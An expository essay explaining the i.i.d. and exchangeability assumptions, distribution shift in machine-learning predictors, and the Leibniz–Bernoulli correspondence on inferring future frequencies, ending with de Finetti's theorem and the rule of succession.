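# Exchangeability, the i.i.d. assumption and Leibniz's objection to inferring future frequencies from past ones

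## Independent, identically distributed and exchangeable observations

The i.i.d. assumption and exchangeability are conditions on how a series of observations arises. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers rely on them when they use past cases to predict new ones, because a past frequency is evidence about the next case only if something connects the two. "I.i.d." means "independent and identically distributed", so each observation comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Exchangeability is weaker and requires only that the order of the observations carries no information. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) calls the i.i.d. assumption the most standard one in machine learning and traces it to the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, whose *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) contains the first theorem on how observed frequencies approach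 probabilities. Leibniz objected to Bernoulli in 1703 that past observations set no limits on how the world may change.

Bernoulli meant the method for much more than games of chance. In one example, from Bing Sung's English translation, 200 of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a man named Titius died within ten years. Bernoulli thought it safe to conclude that Titius has twice as many chances of dying within ten years as of living longer. The inference depends on the assumption that Titius and the 300 lived "in like circumstances". Modern probability theory has several exact versions of that assumption, some much stronger than others.

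### One urn, three ways of drawing

Bernoulli illustrated the problem with an urn of 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles, from which someone who does not know the contents draws one pebble at a time. An urn of three white and two black pebbles has the same ratio and makes the arithmetic easier.

X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on denote the colours of successive pebbles. A distribution assigns a probability to each possible value of an observation. For the first pebble, the distribution is P(X₁ = white) = 3/5 and P(X₁ = black) = 2/5. The joint distribution of several draws assigns a probability to each possible sequence of colours.

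Draws are identically distributed if every position in the sequence has the same probabilities: P(Xᵢ = a) = P(Xⱼ = a) for every colour a and all positions i and j. They are independent if news of some draws leaves the probabilities for the others where they were. In symbols, the joint probability is then a product:

P(X₁ = a₁, …, Xₙ = aₙ) = P(X₁ = a₁) × … × P(Xₙ = aₙ).

Bernoulli's procedure meets both conditions. The person drawing returns each pebble before taking the next, so the urn has the same contents before every draw. White then black has probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and black then white has the same probability, 2/5 × 3/5.

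Now suppose the pebbles stay out after they are drawn. After a white pebble, two white and two black remain, so white then black has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. After a black pebble, three white and one black remain, so black then white has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 3/10. The two orders are again equally likely, but the draws are no longer independent, because the chance that the second pebble is white is 1/2 after a white one and 3/4 after a black one. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance that the second pebble is white is still 3/5.

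Draws of this kind are exchangeable. The general condition is that

P(X₁ = a₁, …, Xₙ = aₙ) = P(X₁ = b₁, …, Xₙ = bₙ)

whenever b₁, …, bₙ is a rearrangement of a₁, …, aₙ. Independent, identically distributed draws always satisfy it, since the order of the factors does not affect a product. The converse fails. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out, exchangeable observations are identically distributed but need not be independent.

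*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes exchangeability using a bag of tiles. Joe writes each observation on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill, who sees the values 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7 but not their order. If the observations are exchangeable, Bill must treat all 30 distinct orderings as equally likely, so the chance that the last observation was a 4 is 2/5.

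In the third way of drawing, the pebble goes back, but before the second draw someone replaces two of the white pebbles with black ones, leaving one white and four black. White then black has probability 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/25, while black then white has probability 2/5 × 1/5 = 2/25. These probabilities differ, so the draws are neither exchangeable nor i.i.d. They are still independent, because the swap takes place whatever the first colour was.

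| Way of drawing | White, white | White, black | Black, white | Black, black | Independent | Identically distributed | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 9/25 | 6/25 | 6/25 | 4/25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without replacement | 3/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pebbles swapped between draws | 3/25 | 12/25 | 2/25 | 8/25 | Yes | No | No |

Draws can remain exchangeable even when the urn's contents change. In Pólya's urn, the person drawing returns each pebble together with an extra one of the same colour. If the urn starts with three white pebbles and two black, white then black has probability 3/5 × 2/6 = 1/5, and black then white has probability 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/5. Pemantle, in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, proves that this equality extends to sequences of any length, and remarks that it "appears to be a stroke of luck". Draws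 from the swapped urn are not exchangeable because an outside change occurs at a particular point in the sequence, so a pebble's position matters.

### When a past frequency is evidence

Past frequencies of independent observations help predict future ones only when the observer does not know the underlying probabilities. If someone draws with replacement from an urn known to hold three white and two black pebbles, the chance of another white is still exactly 3/5 after ten whites in a row. If the observer does not know the urn's contents, the draws are evidence about them, and the contents fix the probabilities for the next draw.

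Shafer and Vovk give the example of two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and another that lands tails with probability 0.9. An observer who thinks it equally likely that either coin is in use must average the two joint distributions. For two tosses, this gives a probability of 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed order. The probability of heads is 0.5 before any toss, and after one head the probability of a second is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The tosses are independent given the coin, but for someone who does not know which coin it is, they are dependent and exchangeable. This dependence makes it possible to learn from past tosses. Any average of i.i.d. distributions is exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem establishes the converse for infinite sequences.

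The distribution of a short exchangeable sequence need not be an average of i.i.d. distributions. Another of Shafer and Vovk's distributions gives two heads probability 0.10, two tails 0.10 and each mixed order 0.40. It is exchangeable, but one head makes a second less likely, which cannot happen in an average of i.i.d. distributions. In the small urn without replacement, each white pebble likewise makes another less likely, and after three white pebbles the next is certain to be black. Exchangeability alone therefore does not guarantee that a frequency seen so far will continue. The effect almost disappears in Bernoulli's larger urn, where drawing one white pebble lowers the chance that the next is white only from 0.6 to 2,999/4,999, or about 0.5999.

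### Stationarity and total variation distance

The order of observations matters in many series, such as daily temperatures, where a warm day tends to follow a warm day. A common requirement for such data is stationarity, which means that the probabilities do not change over time. *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) gives the usual definition, in which the stretches (Xₜ, …, Xₜ₊ₘ) and (Xₜ₊ₖ, …, Xₜ₊ₖ₊ₘ) have the same joint distribution for every time t and all non-negative integers m and k.

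The urn can also produce a series of this kind. Suppose that the person drawing with replacement tosses a fair coin before every draw after the first, and on heads reports the previous colour again instead of drawing. Every report is white with probability 3/5, but the colours now tend to come in runs. White, white, black has probability 12/125, or about 0.10, while white, black, white has probability 9/250, or about 0.04, so the reports are stationary but not exchangeable. For infinite sequences, i.i.d. implies exchangeable and exchangeable implies stationary, but neither converse holds.

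All these conditions either hold or fail. To measure how badly one fails, statisticians often use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

With infinitely many events, the maximum becomes a supremum. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcomes. The distance between a draw from the original urn and one from the swapped urn is 3/5 − 1/5 = 2/5.

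This distance also applies to joint distributions. Two drawn pebbles differ in colour with probability 12/25 if the first is put back before the second draw, and 3/5 if it is not. No other event has a larger difference in probability between the two procedures, so the distance between them is 0.12. With 5,000 pebbles the distance is below 0.0001, so the distinction between i.i.d. and merely exchangeable hardly matters for two draws.

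### Predictors, risk and deployment

In machine learning an observation usually has two parts, the features X and the label Y. For an email filter, X might record the words, links and sender of a message, and Y whether the message is spam. The training data are past messages with known labels, (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ). The developers use these to make a predictor h, a rule that takes a message's features X and outputs a guess h(X) at its label.

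A loss function ℓ attaches a cost to each guess. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, though developers who mind losing a job offer more than seeing an advertisement can choose other numbers. The risk of the predictor is its average loss on new messages from a stated distribution P:

R(h) = E ℓ(h(X), Y), where E is the average under P.

The i.i.d. assumption is part of the setup of the standard learning task, before any theorem is stated. In the textbook *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2026) assumes that the training pairs are drawn i.i.d. from an unknown but fixed distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution.

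Developers cannot compute the risk because P is unknown, but they can compute the filter's average error on messages they already have. If the filter misfiles 30 of 1,000 labelled messages that were not used to build it, its observed error is 3 percent, and they hope that the risk is close to that. This is the same problem as Bernoulli's, with messages as pebbles, misfiled messages as black pebbles, and the risk as the unknown share of black pebbles.

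Deployment is the use of the filter on new messages after training. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the cases in deployment. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.05, a filter with a true error rate of 3 percent in training conditions has a true error rate of at most 8 percent in deployment, because the probability of any event, including the filter misfiling a message, differs by at most 0.05 between them.

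Distribution shifts differ in kind as well as in size. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) studies filters for phishing, fraudulent messages that try to extract personal information. It splits the distribution into the frequency of the features, P(x), and the relation of label to features, P(y | x). Either can change without the other. If shops send more advertisements in December but the signs of spam stay the same, only P(x) changes, which is called covariate shift. If fraudsters begin to copy the wording of real delivery notices, a phrase that used to mark a genuine message no longer does, and P(y | x) changes. Drift is gradual distribution shift, and Fernando and Komninos describe it as the reason phishing filters slowly become obsolete.

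### Dependence and a changed distribution

The i.i.d. assumption can fail because the observations depend on one another or because their distribution changes. Seldin writes that if the training data are dependent, the observed error may approach the risk more slowly than the theorems state, or never approach it, and that if new cases come from another distribution, the observed error may still converge, but to the risk under the training distribution rather than the new one.

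A larger sample can make up for some kinds of dependence, but not all. In the urn series where a coin toss decides whether to repeat the last colour, 3,000 reports estimate the share of white about as precisely as 1,000 independent draws would. But if someone draws a single pebble and reports its colour for ever, the observed frequency is 0 or 1 rather than 3/5, however long the series. Theorems for dependent data therefore need some condition that makes the dependence fade. Mohri and Rostamizadeh assume that events far apart in time are nearly independent.

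When the distribution has changed, more data from the old one cannot correct the estimate. A million draws from the original urn will put the estimated share of white close to 3/5, but after the swap the true share is 1/5. The observer needs draws from the new urn, or some knowledge of how it relates to the old one. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the worst case, in which the pictures look the same as before but every "cat" now counts as a "dog" and every "dog" as a "cat". Without labels from the new situation, no method can distinguish this from no change.

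It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred, since a long run of black pebbles could come from repeated reports or from a swap. According to *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (2025), statisticians often design their tests against one particular alternative, such as serial dependence or a structural break (an abrupt change in the distribution). Often nobody checks. Mohri and Rostamizadeh observe that the i.i.d. assumption is neither tested nor derived from any analysis of the data.

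Both failures can occur at once. When the distribution changes over time, a predictor no longer has a single risk, so Mohri and Rostamizadeh write R(h, t) for its risk at time t. An email filter in use faces this problem because spammers see which messages get through and rewrite the rest, so the filter's decisions today affect the messages it receives tomorrow. In Seldin's example of such feedback, which involves no adversary, a network operator predicts congestion on a link from past data and reroutes traffic to avoid it, which makes the prediction false.

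## Bernoulli's theorem and Leibniz's objection

Jacob Bernoulli asked whether someone who cannot count the pebbles in an urn can learn their ratio from draws alone, and with what certainty. *The difficult birth of stochastics* (Mattmüller, 2014) dates Bernoulli's complete proof that this is possible to about 1689. Poor health, other work and a shortage of data for the applications he had planned kept him from publishing it. In April 1703 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in a postscript that he had heard of Bernoulli's work on probability and would like to see more of it. Their letters on the subject, available in English in *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing* (Leibniz and Bernoulli), continued until 1705, the year Bernoulli died.

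### Does certainty have a ceiling?

In a letter of 3 October 1703, Bernoulli wrote that we can count the ways in which two dice give a seven or an eight, but not the ways in which a man of twenty might die before a man of sixty. He proposed using observations for the second case. If the younger man outlived the older in 1,000 pairs and died first in another 500, Bernoulli would conclude that a man of twenty is twice as likely to outlive a man of sixty as to die before him.

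Bernoulli thought that even the stupidest man knows by instinct that more observations make a mistake less likely. He asked how far the improvement goes. As observations accumulate, the probability of having found the true ratio might rise above any level short of certainty, or the problem might have an "asymptote", a level that this probability never passes. In the *Ars Conjectandi* he gives 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 as examples of such a level, and admits that if one existed, the attempt to learn ratios from trials would fail.

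The certainty gained from more observations can have a ceiling, as it would with endless reports of a single pebble's colour. Bernoulli told Leibniz that he had found no ceiling for the kind of trials he had in mind, and that he could calculate how many were needed for any degree of certainty. In Sung's English translation, he promises to finish his book "after I have solved" the problem, which suggests that he did not yet have a proof. Beeley's *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi* prints the Latin text, in which he has already solved it.

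### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that an urn holds white and black pebbles in the ratio r to s, and let t = r + s. Someone draws N times, returning each pebble, and K of the draws are white. For any number c, however large, Bernoulli's theorem gives a number of draws N for which

P( |K/N − r/t| ≤ 1/t ) > c/(c + 1).

The odds are then better than c to 1 that the observed share of white lies within 1/t of the true share. Writing the same ratio with larger numbers narrows the limits. Bernoulli writes 3:2 as 30:20, so t is 50 and the limits are 29/50 and 31/50, or 0.58 and 0.62. For odds of 1,000 to 1, he finds that 25,550 draws are enough.

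The limits need some width because the observed proportion becomes less likely to match the true one exactly as the number of draws increases. The probability that exactly three-fifths of the draws are white is about 0.35 for five draws and 0.005 for 25,550.

The proof compares the probabilities of the possible counts of white pebbles. The probability of exactly k whites is

P(K = k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × (3/5)ᵏ × (2/5)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

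With 25,550 draws, the most probable count is 15,330. The limits of 0.58 and 0.62 correspond to counts of 14,819 and 15,841, each 511 away from it. Bernoulli treats the two directions separately. Going down from 15,330, the argument has four steps:

1. A count of k is more probable than a count of k − 1 by the factor 3(N − k + 1)/2k. This factor is barely above 1 next to the peak and grows with distance from it, reaching about 1.086 at the lower limit.
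2. In the last 211 of the 511 steps down to the limit, the factor is at least 1.05. Since 1.05 multiplied by itself 211 times exceeds 29,000, a count of 15,330 is more than 29,000 times as probable as a count of 14,819.
3. Because the factors keep growing, every count between the limit and the peak is also more than 29,000 times as probable as the count 511 places below it. The 511 counts from 14,819 to 15,329 are therefore, taken together, more than 29,000 times as probable as the next 511 counts down.
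4. Exactly 29 groups of 511 counts lie below the limit, and each is less probable than the group above it. All 29 together therefore have less than 29/29,000, or one thousandth, of the probability of the counts just inside the limit.

Above the peak there are 19 outlying groups, and 24,728 draws are enough, so the larger number covers both sides. (Sung's text attaches the formulas to the wrong sides in this example, but the figures are right.)

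The numbers of outlying groups stay at 29 and 19 however many draws there are, while the factors multiply over more and more steps, so the odds grow without limit. Odds of 10,000 to 1 take 31,258 draws, and each further factor of ten takes only 5,708 more, so odds of 100,000 to 1 take 36,966.

Bernoulli first made the argument with an infinite number of draws, then added the finite calculation for readers who distrusted reasoning about infinity. Bolthausen and Wüthrich (2013), in *Bernoulli's Law of Large Numbers*, point out that the infinite version needs uniform convergence, a concept mathematicians of his time did not have. They also point out that the finite version gives an explicit exponential bound. The bound requires more draws than necessary, since by their calculation 6,520 would be enough.

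Bernoulli's argument first uses the i.i.d. assumption in the formula for P(K = k), before the comparison begins. He satisfies it by having each pebble returned, but does not list it as an assumption. According to Oscar Sheynin, who translated Part IV of the book as *On the Law of Large Numbers* (Bernoulli, 2005), Abraham de Moivre was the first to mention independence, in 1712.

### Leibniz's reply

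Leibniz replied in late 1703. Beeley and the English edition of the letters date the reply 3 December, while Mattmüller and *Quelques échanges* (Bernoulli and Leibniz, 2006), Norbert Meusnier's annotated French translation, date it 26 November. Leibniz called estimating probabilities extremely useful, though he thought that law and politics needed a careful list of all the circumstances more than fine calculation. He then gave three reasons for doubting that trials could yield a perfect estimate.

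One reason Leibniz gave was that contingent events depend on infinitely many circumstances and so cannot be determined by a finite number of trials. Beeley traces this to Leibniz's wider philosophy and to his experience as a lawyer and diplomat, which had taught him that two cases rarely share all their circumstances, so one can seldom serve as a model for another.

Leibniz also doubted that the future would resemble the past. He wrote that nature has habits, which come from the return of causes, but that they hold only "for the most part", a phrase he put in Greek. Schneider (1984), in *The Role of Leibniz and Jakob Bernoulli for the Development of Probability*, explains that the phrase is Aristotle's and came from medicine, where an author might write that a disease is fatal "in most cases". Sung translates it as "in general", which makes the exceptions easier to miss. Leibniz also gave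 a medical example, writing that new diseases keep appearing and that a study of past deaths, however large, does not limit what nature may do later.

His remaining argument came from geometry. Astronomers who work out a comet's path from a few sightings assume it is a conic section or some other simple curve, but infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. To prove this, Leibniz took one such curve, picked a new point off it, and drew another regular curve through the old points and the new one. The new point can lie in infinitely many places, so there are infinitely many curves. He compared the sighted points to observed outcomes and the curve to the underlying law.

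A small example shows what this means for prediction. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the line y = x. They also lie on every curve of the form

y = x + a·x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever the value of a. At x = 3 the line has height 3 and the curve has height 3 + 6a, which can be any number at all.

The argument from infinity is about whether a finite record can reveal a ratio that exists now. The argument from new diseases is about whether that ratio will last, even if a finite record can reveal it. The argument from curves applies to both questions, since a constant ratio is only one of the laws that fit a given record.

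Leibniz finally conceded that, although experience could not provide a perfect estimate, an empirical one would still be useful and sufficient in practice. He kept to this view in a letter of 1714, where he judged boys and girls equally likely at birth because their numbers are nearly equal. He added that what happens most often is also the most feasible "in the present state of things", which leaves open the possibility that this could change.

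Bernoulli had also asked for data, and in particular for a treatise on life annuities by the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt. Leibniz owned a copy but never managed to find it. (Sung's translation has de Witt writing about "resurrections", apparently because the Latin for income for life can also mean a return to life.)

### Infinity, π and simple curves

Bernoulli replied on 20 April 1704. He restated his theorem for an urn with two white pebbles to every black one, then asked Leibniz to imagine a human body in place of the urn. He argued that the body contains the causes of disease as the urn contains pebbles, and that observation can show how much nearer to death an old man is than a young one. He used much of the same material in chapter 4 of Part IV of the *Ars Conjectandi*, where he answers the objections of "some learned men" without naming Leibniz.

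Bernoulli did not think it mattered if the diseases were infinitely many. Two infinite quantities can have a finite ratio, and one can express that ratio as closely as practice requires. In the book he adds that the number of diseases is immense rather than infinite.

Bernoulli was right on this point, although the ratio of two infinities is a shaky way to put it. Half the whole numbers are even if one counts them in the usual order, but only a third are if one lists two odd numbers, then an even one, and so on, so two infinite classes do not determine a ratio by themselves. The theorem does not need them to, because its proof requires only a probability that stays the same from one trial to the next. A wheel whose rim is three-fifths white can stop at infinitely many points, yet repeated spins behave exactly like draws from the urn, and 25,550 of them give the same odds.

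Bernoulli also answers the objection that the number of pebbles is definite while the number of diseases is not. He writes that both numbers are equally uncertain to us, and that whatever God has created is thereby determinate. Even a reader who accepts the theology can object that a quantity may be determinate at every moment and still change over time.

In August 1704 Bernoulli added a comparison with π. Nobody can write out π in full, but Archimedes showed that it lies between 223/71 and 22/7, which is close enough for use. Leibniz replied in November that the cases differ. He argued that continuing the calculation of π always brings one nearer to the truth, while adding observations of diseases gives no such certainty, because the things observed are not connected in the same way, at least as far as we can tell.

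Leibniz had the stronger argument in this exchange. Archimedes proved his limits, so no later calculation can overturn them. Bernoulli's limits hold only with high probability, even when the ratio is constant. If the ratio changes, further draws can move the estimate away from its earlier value. The comparison shows that an inexact ratio can be useful, but Leibniz had already accepted that.

The translations contradict each other on what Bernoulli thought of the comet example. He calls it "almost apropos" in Sung's version and almost "hors de propos" (beside the point) in Meusnier's. The French fits the context better, since Bernoulli then says he would never use the example to prove his proposition.

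He nevertheless tried to turn it to his advantage. Five points on a parabola support the parabola more strongly than four, he argued, because the fifth rules out infinitely many curves that pass through the other four. That is true, but it does not narrow the prediction. If a fourth observation at (3, 3) joins the three points above, it rules out every curve in the family except the line itself. Yet the curves

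y = x + b·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

pass through all four points, and at x = 4 they can have any height. However many curves an observation excludes, those that remain still disagree completely about the next one.

Bernoulli saw this, and admitted that any conjecture from such observations would be flimsy without the premise that the curve is simple. He thought the premise sound because he believed nature everywhere follows the simplest paths. But this assumption about the world has to come from outside the observations, and the theorem relies on one of the same kind. "White has probability 3/5 at every draw" is a simple law, but "white has probability 3/5 for the first 25,550 draws and 1/2 afterwards" fits the first 25,550 draws exactly as well.

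### The changed urn

Bernoulli replied briefly to the point about new diseases in April 1704. If diseases multiply over time, he wrote, people must make new observations, and anyone who judged the lifespans of people before the biblical Flood by figures from the London or Paris of his own day would go badly wrong. In the book, he adds that the same would be true of the pebbles if someone changed their number in the urn.

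This is a large concession, even in Bernoulli's own example. An observer draws 25,550 times from an urn of 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles and finds a share of white close to 0.6. If someone then exchanges 500 of the white pebbles for black ones, the urn holds 2,500 of each, and the probability of white on the next draw is 1/2, which is outside the limits of 0.58 and 0.62.

The 25,550 draws have the same joint distribution whether or not the exchange is about to happen, so the total variation distance between the two cases is zero. No calculation on these draws can therefore give the observer a better than even chance of telling which case holds.

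An observer can detect the change from fresh draws, but only by keeping them separate from the old ones. Once the urn has changed, the long record that Bernoulli's theorem recommends becomes a handicap. An observer who suspects nothing and adds each new draw to the running total will, on average, make about 6,400 further draws before the overall share of white falls below 0.58, and about 230,000 before it falls to 0.51. Someone who started a new count at the exchange would find a share between 0.45 and 0.55 in about 95 percent of samples of only 400 draws.

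Bernoulli's advice to make new observations therefore helps only people who know when to start making them. His example of the Flood obscures this difficulty because it concerns the distant past, when conditions were obviously different. Leibniz was asking about the future, which nobody can sample in advance. If someone changed the ratio in the urn after every 25,550 draws, an observer who followed Bernoulli's advice would have an accurate estimate of each ratio only once it no longer applied.

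How much harm this does depends on the speed of change. If the share of white drifted from 0.600 to 0.599 over 25,550 draws, the estimate would be slightly out of date but still well within Bernoulli's limits. An insurer who renews a mortality table every few years relies on change being this slow. But past draws again cannot establish that change will be slow, and sometimes it is not. Sheynin's foreword to Bernoulli describes a mid-nineteenth-century case in which patients who had a limb amputated under the newly introduced anaesthesia sometimes died of bronchitis, a cause of death that earlier records of amputations could not have contained.

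Historians who have studied the exchange mostly agree that Leibniz's objection bears on Bernoulli's assumption of stable conditions. Meusnier, in a note to Bernoulli and Leibniz, calls the remark about new diseases very judicious, because the method is valid only under stationary conditions. Schneider writes that Bernoulli took it for granted that the probability he wanted would stay stable for long enough, and that Leibniz was disputing the use of the urn as a model for things like human mortality. Sheynin finds Leibniz's arguments hardly convincing. This is a fair judgment of the argument from infinity, but it overlooks how little Bernoulli had to say about changing conditions.

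The last lines of the *Ars Conjectandi* suggest that Bernoulli was not troubled by the difficulty. He writes that if observations of all events continued through eternity, people would find that everything happens in fixed ratios, and would have to recognise a kind of fate even in the most accidental events. The theorem cannot show that all underlying ratios are fixed, because it assumes a fixed ratio in order to show that observed shares settle down.

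### From the ratio to the sample, and back

Bernoulli's use of his theorem has another gap, which would exist even if the ratio in an urn never changed. The theorem shows that, given a known ratio, the observed share will probably be close to it. Bernoulli wanted to infer from an observed share that the unknown ratio is probably close to it. That inference doesn't follow from the theorem, because one statement can be true while the other is false.

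Suppose a workshop makes 999 urns with equal numbers of white and black pebbles for every urn with a 3:2 ratio of white to black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 100 times, returning each pebble before the next draw. For either kind of urn, the probability that the observed share of white will be within 0.09 of the true share is at least 94 percent. Now suppose 60 of the 100 draws are white. In a million repetitions of the whole procedure, about 1,000 would involve a 3:2 urn, and about 81 of those would give exactly 60 whites. The other 999,000 would involve an equal urn, and about 10,800 of those would also give exactly 60. So after 60 whites, the probability that the true share is within 0.09 of the observed 0.6 is less than 1 percent.

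The difference arises because 3:2 urns are rare, which the theorem does not take into account. Inferring a probability for the ratio from the sample requires knowing or assuming how probable the various ratios were before the draws began. Thomas Bayes later treated the problem this way.

Bernoulli seems not to have noticed that a step was missing. According to Schneider, he could imagine two urns with different ratios giving the same observed share in a small number of draws, but thought that a large number ruled this out. He would have been right for the workshop, because after 25,550 draws with 60 percent white, the evidence for a 3:2 urn would far outweigh odds of 999 to 1 against it. But that conclusion still depends on the starting odds, and a long enough sample makes them unimportant only if they did not exclude the true ratio. There is also a smaller circularity, because Bernoulli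 calculated 25,550 from the ratio 3:2, which the observer is supposed not to know. This matters little in practice, since his method gives 25,256 for a 1:1 urn.

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the criticism in 1921, writing that Bernoulli "proves the direct theorem only". Sheynin, who quotes the remark, considers it unjust because de Moivre later made the same mistake and claimed without hesitation to have solved both problems. That may excuse Bernoulli, but his proof still lacks the step from observed frequencies to an unknown probability.

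Some historians have credited Leibniz with seeing this gap. The statistician Arthur Dempster, in his preface to Sung, disagrees, and so does Schneider. Leibniz does not discuss the difference between reasoning from ratio to sample and from sample to ratio in his letters. No solution to that problem would answer his worry about new diseases, because 25,550 draws could reveal at most what the urn contained during the drawing.

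## What exchangeability adds and what it takes for granted

Bayes's method for inferring an unknown ratio from a sample assumes that a fixed ratio exists. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who considers the order of the observations irrelevant already reasons as if there were one. He began this research at a statistics institute in Rome and continued it after 1931 while working as an actuary for an insurance company in Trieste (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996, *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics*).

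### From exchangeable draws to an unknown ratio

De Finetti's theorem applies to an infinite sequence of observations with two possible values, such as white and black. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state it as follows. If the sequence is exchangeable, exactly one distribution μ over the numbers p from 0 to 1 satisfies

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

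for every n and every sequence of n colours with k whites. The product pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of that sequence in independent draws from an urn whose share of white is p. The integral averages it over all values of p, weighted by μ. In Shafer and Vovk's example of the two coins, μ gives half its weight to 0.9 and half to 0.1.

The theorem holds because drawing without replacement from a large urn is almost the same as drawing with replacement:

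1. Take a stretch of N draws, much longer than n, and suppose that K of them are white. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of the K whites equally likely, so the first n draws behave like draws without replacement from an urn of N pebbles, K of them white.
2. If N is large, removing a few pebbles hardly changes the urn. With three-fifths of the pebbles white, the sequence white, white, black has probability 0.2 in an urn of 5, 0.148 in an urn of 50 and 0.14404 in an urn of 5,000. With replacement it has probability 0.144.
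3. The observer does not know K, so the probability of the sequence is an average over the possible values of the share K/N.
4. As N grows, the distribution of K/N approaches a limit, which is μ, and the draws without replacement become draws with replacement.

The number p need not be the proportion of anything in the world. For example, the contents of a Pólya urn change after every draw. If the urn starts with three white pebbles and two black, μ has the density 12p²(1 − p). Someone who sees only the colours drawn could never distinguish this urn from one whose fixed contents were chosen at random according to μ.

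Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to observations of almost any kind, such as emails with their labels. A whole distribution Q then takes the place of p:

P(X₁ in A₁, …, Xₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ Q(A₁) × … × Q(Aₙ) dμ(Q).

There are exceptions, but only for sets of possible observations so irregular that Hewitt and Savage knew of none that mattered in applied science.

### The rule of succession

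To predict the next observation, one needs a particular μ. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, which treats all values of p alike. The probability of a given sequence with k whites in n draws is then

∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

The same sequence followed by another white has probability (k + 1)!(n − k)!/(n + 2)!. Dividing this by the first expression gives the probability that the next draw is white:

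P(Xₙ₊₁ = white, given k whites in n draws) = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Statisticians call this the rule of succession, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. A Pólya urn that starts with one pebble of each colour follows it exactly, since after k whites in n draws the urn holds k + 1 white pebbles out of n + 2.

In Bernoulli's example, 200 of 300 men like Titius died within ten years. The rule gives Titius a probability of 201/302, or about 0.666, of dying within ten years, which is almost Bernoulli's two-thirds. Given the 200 deaths, there is also a probability of about 95 percent that the unknown share p lies between 0.61 and 0.72. Bernoulli could not derive a probability for the ratio given the sample, so this result closes the gap in his argument.

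This conclusion depends on the premise that Titius and the 300 men are exchangeable, and on the choice of μ. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some μ exists but does not determine which one to use. For the workshop that makes 999 equal urns for every 3:2 urn, μ puts 0.999 of its weight on 1/2 and 0.001 on 3/5. After 60 whites in 100 draws, the next draw is white with probability 0.501. The rule of succession gives 61/102, or 0.598, for the same draws. Both calculations assume that the draws are exchangeable, and they differ only because they start from different choices of μ.

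The uniform distribution is also not the only reasonable way to represent ignorance. Someone could equally well spread belief evenly over p², the probability that two men both die. The predictive rule is then (k + 2)/(n + 3), which gives 2/3 before any observations instead of 1/2. For Bernoulli's 300 men it gives 202/303, or exactly 2/3, so with that many observations the choice of distribution hardly matters.

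Stronger initial opinions take more data to outweigh. Both rules have the form (k + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b act like white and black draws made in advance. With a = b = 50, the prediction for Titius is 0.625, but with 2,000 deaths among 3,000 men it would be 0.661. Corrado Gini, who later headed the institute in Rome where de Finetti worked, used distributions that lead to rules of this form in 1911 to study the ratio of boys to girls at birth.

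### Exchangeability as a judgement

Bernoulli thought that God had fixed the ratio and people had to discover it. For de Finetti, a probability was one person's degree of belief, shown by the bets they would accept, and he often declared that probability does not exist. On this view, exchangeability is a judgement that the order of the observations is irrelevant. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes the theorem as a result about exchangeable beliefs. To be consistent, a person with such beliefs must bet as if an unknown p governed every draw, whether or not anything in the world corresponds to p.

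Few of de Finetti's Italian colleagues shared this view. He later thanked the American statistician Savage for the fact that people no longer saw his work as "a blasphemous but harmless heresy".

The subjective reading removes an assumption that nobody could check, that a constant chance lies behind the observations. But it also gives a weaker guarantee. If its conditions hold, Bernoulli's theorem establishes how often an estimate will be close to the truth, whereas de Finetti's theorem establishes only which beliefs are consistent with one another, and a person with perfectly consistent beliefs can still lose every bet.

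Exchangeability is a much stronger assumption than it sounds. Anyone who judges an infinite sequence of draws exchangeable must believe with probability 1 that the share of white will settle down to some limit. This person therefore accepts Bernoulli's closing thought, that everything happens in fixed ratios, before the first draw.

No evidence can overturn that belief as long as the observer assumes exchangeability. Suppose an urn yields 60 percent white in 25,550 draws and then, after someone has changed its contents, 50 percent white in another 25,550. An observer who began with the uniform distribution and still assumes exchangeability will be almost certain that the share of white is within 0.01 of 0.55, a ratio the urn never had. A sensible person would notice the break and stop assuming exchangeability, but the formula that turns observations into predictions does not allow for that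 change of mind.

### When the order matters

Someone who expects one of Leibniz's new diseases to appear at some unknown time thinks the order of the observations matters. In de Finetti's terms, the observations are not exchangeable for that person, so the theorem does not apply.

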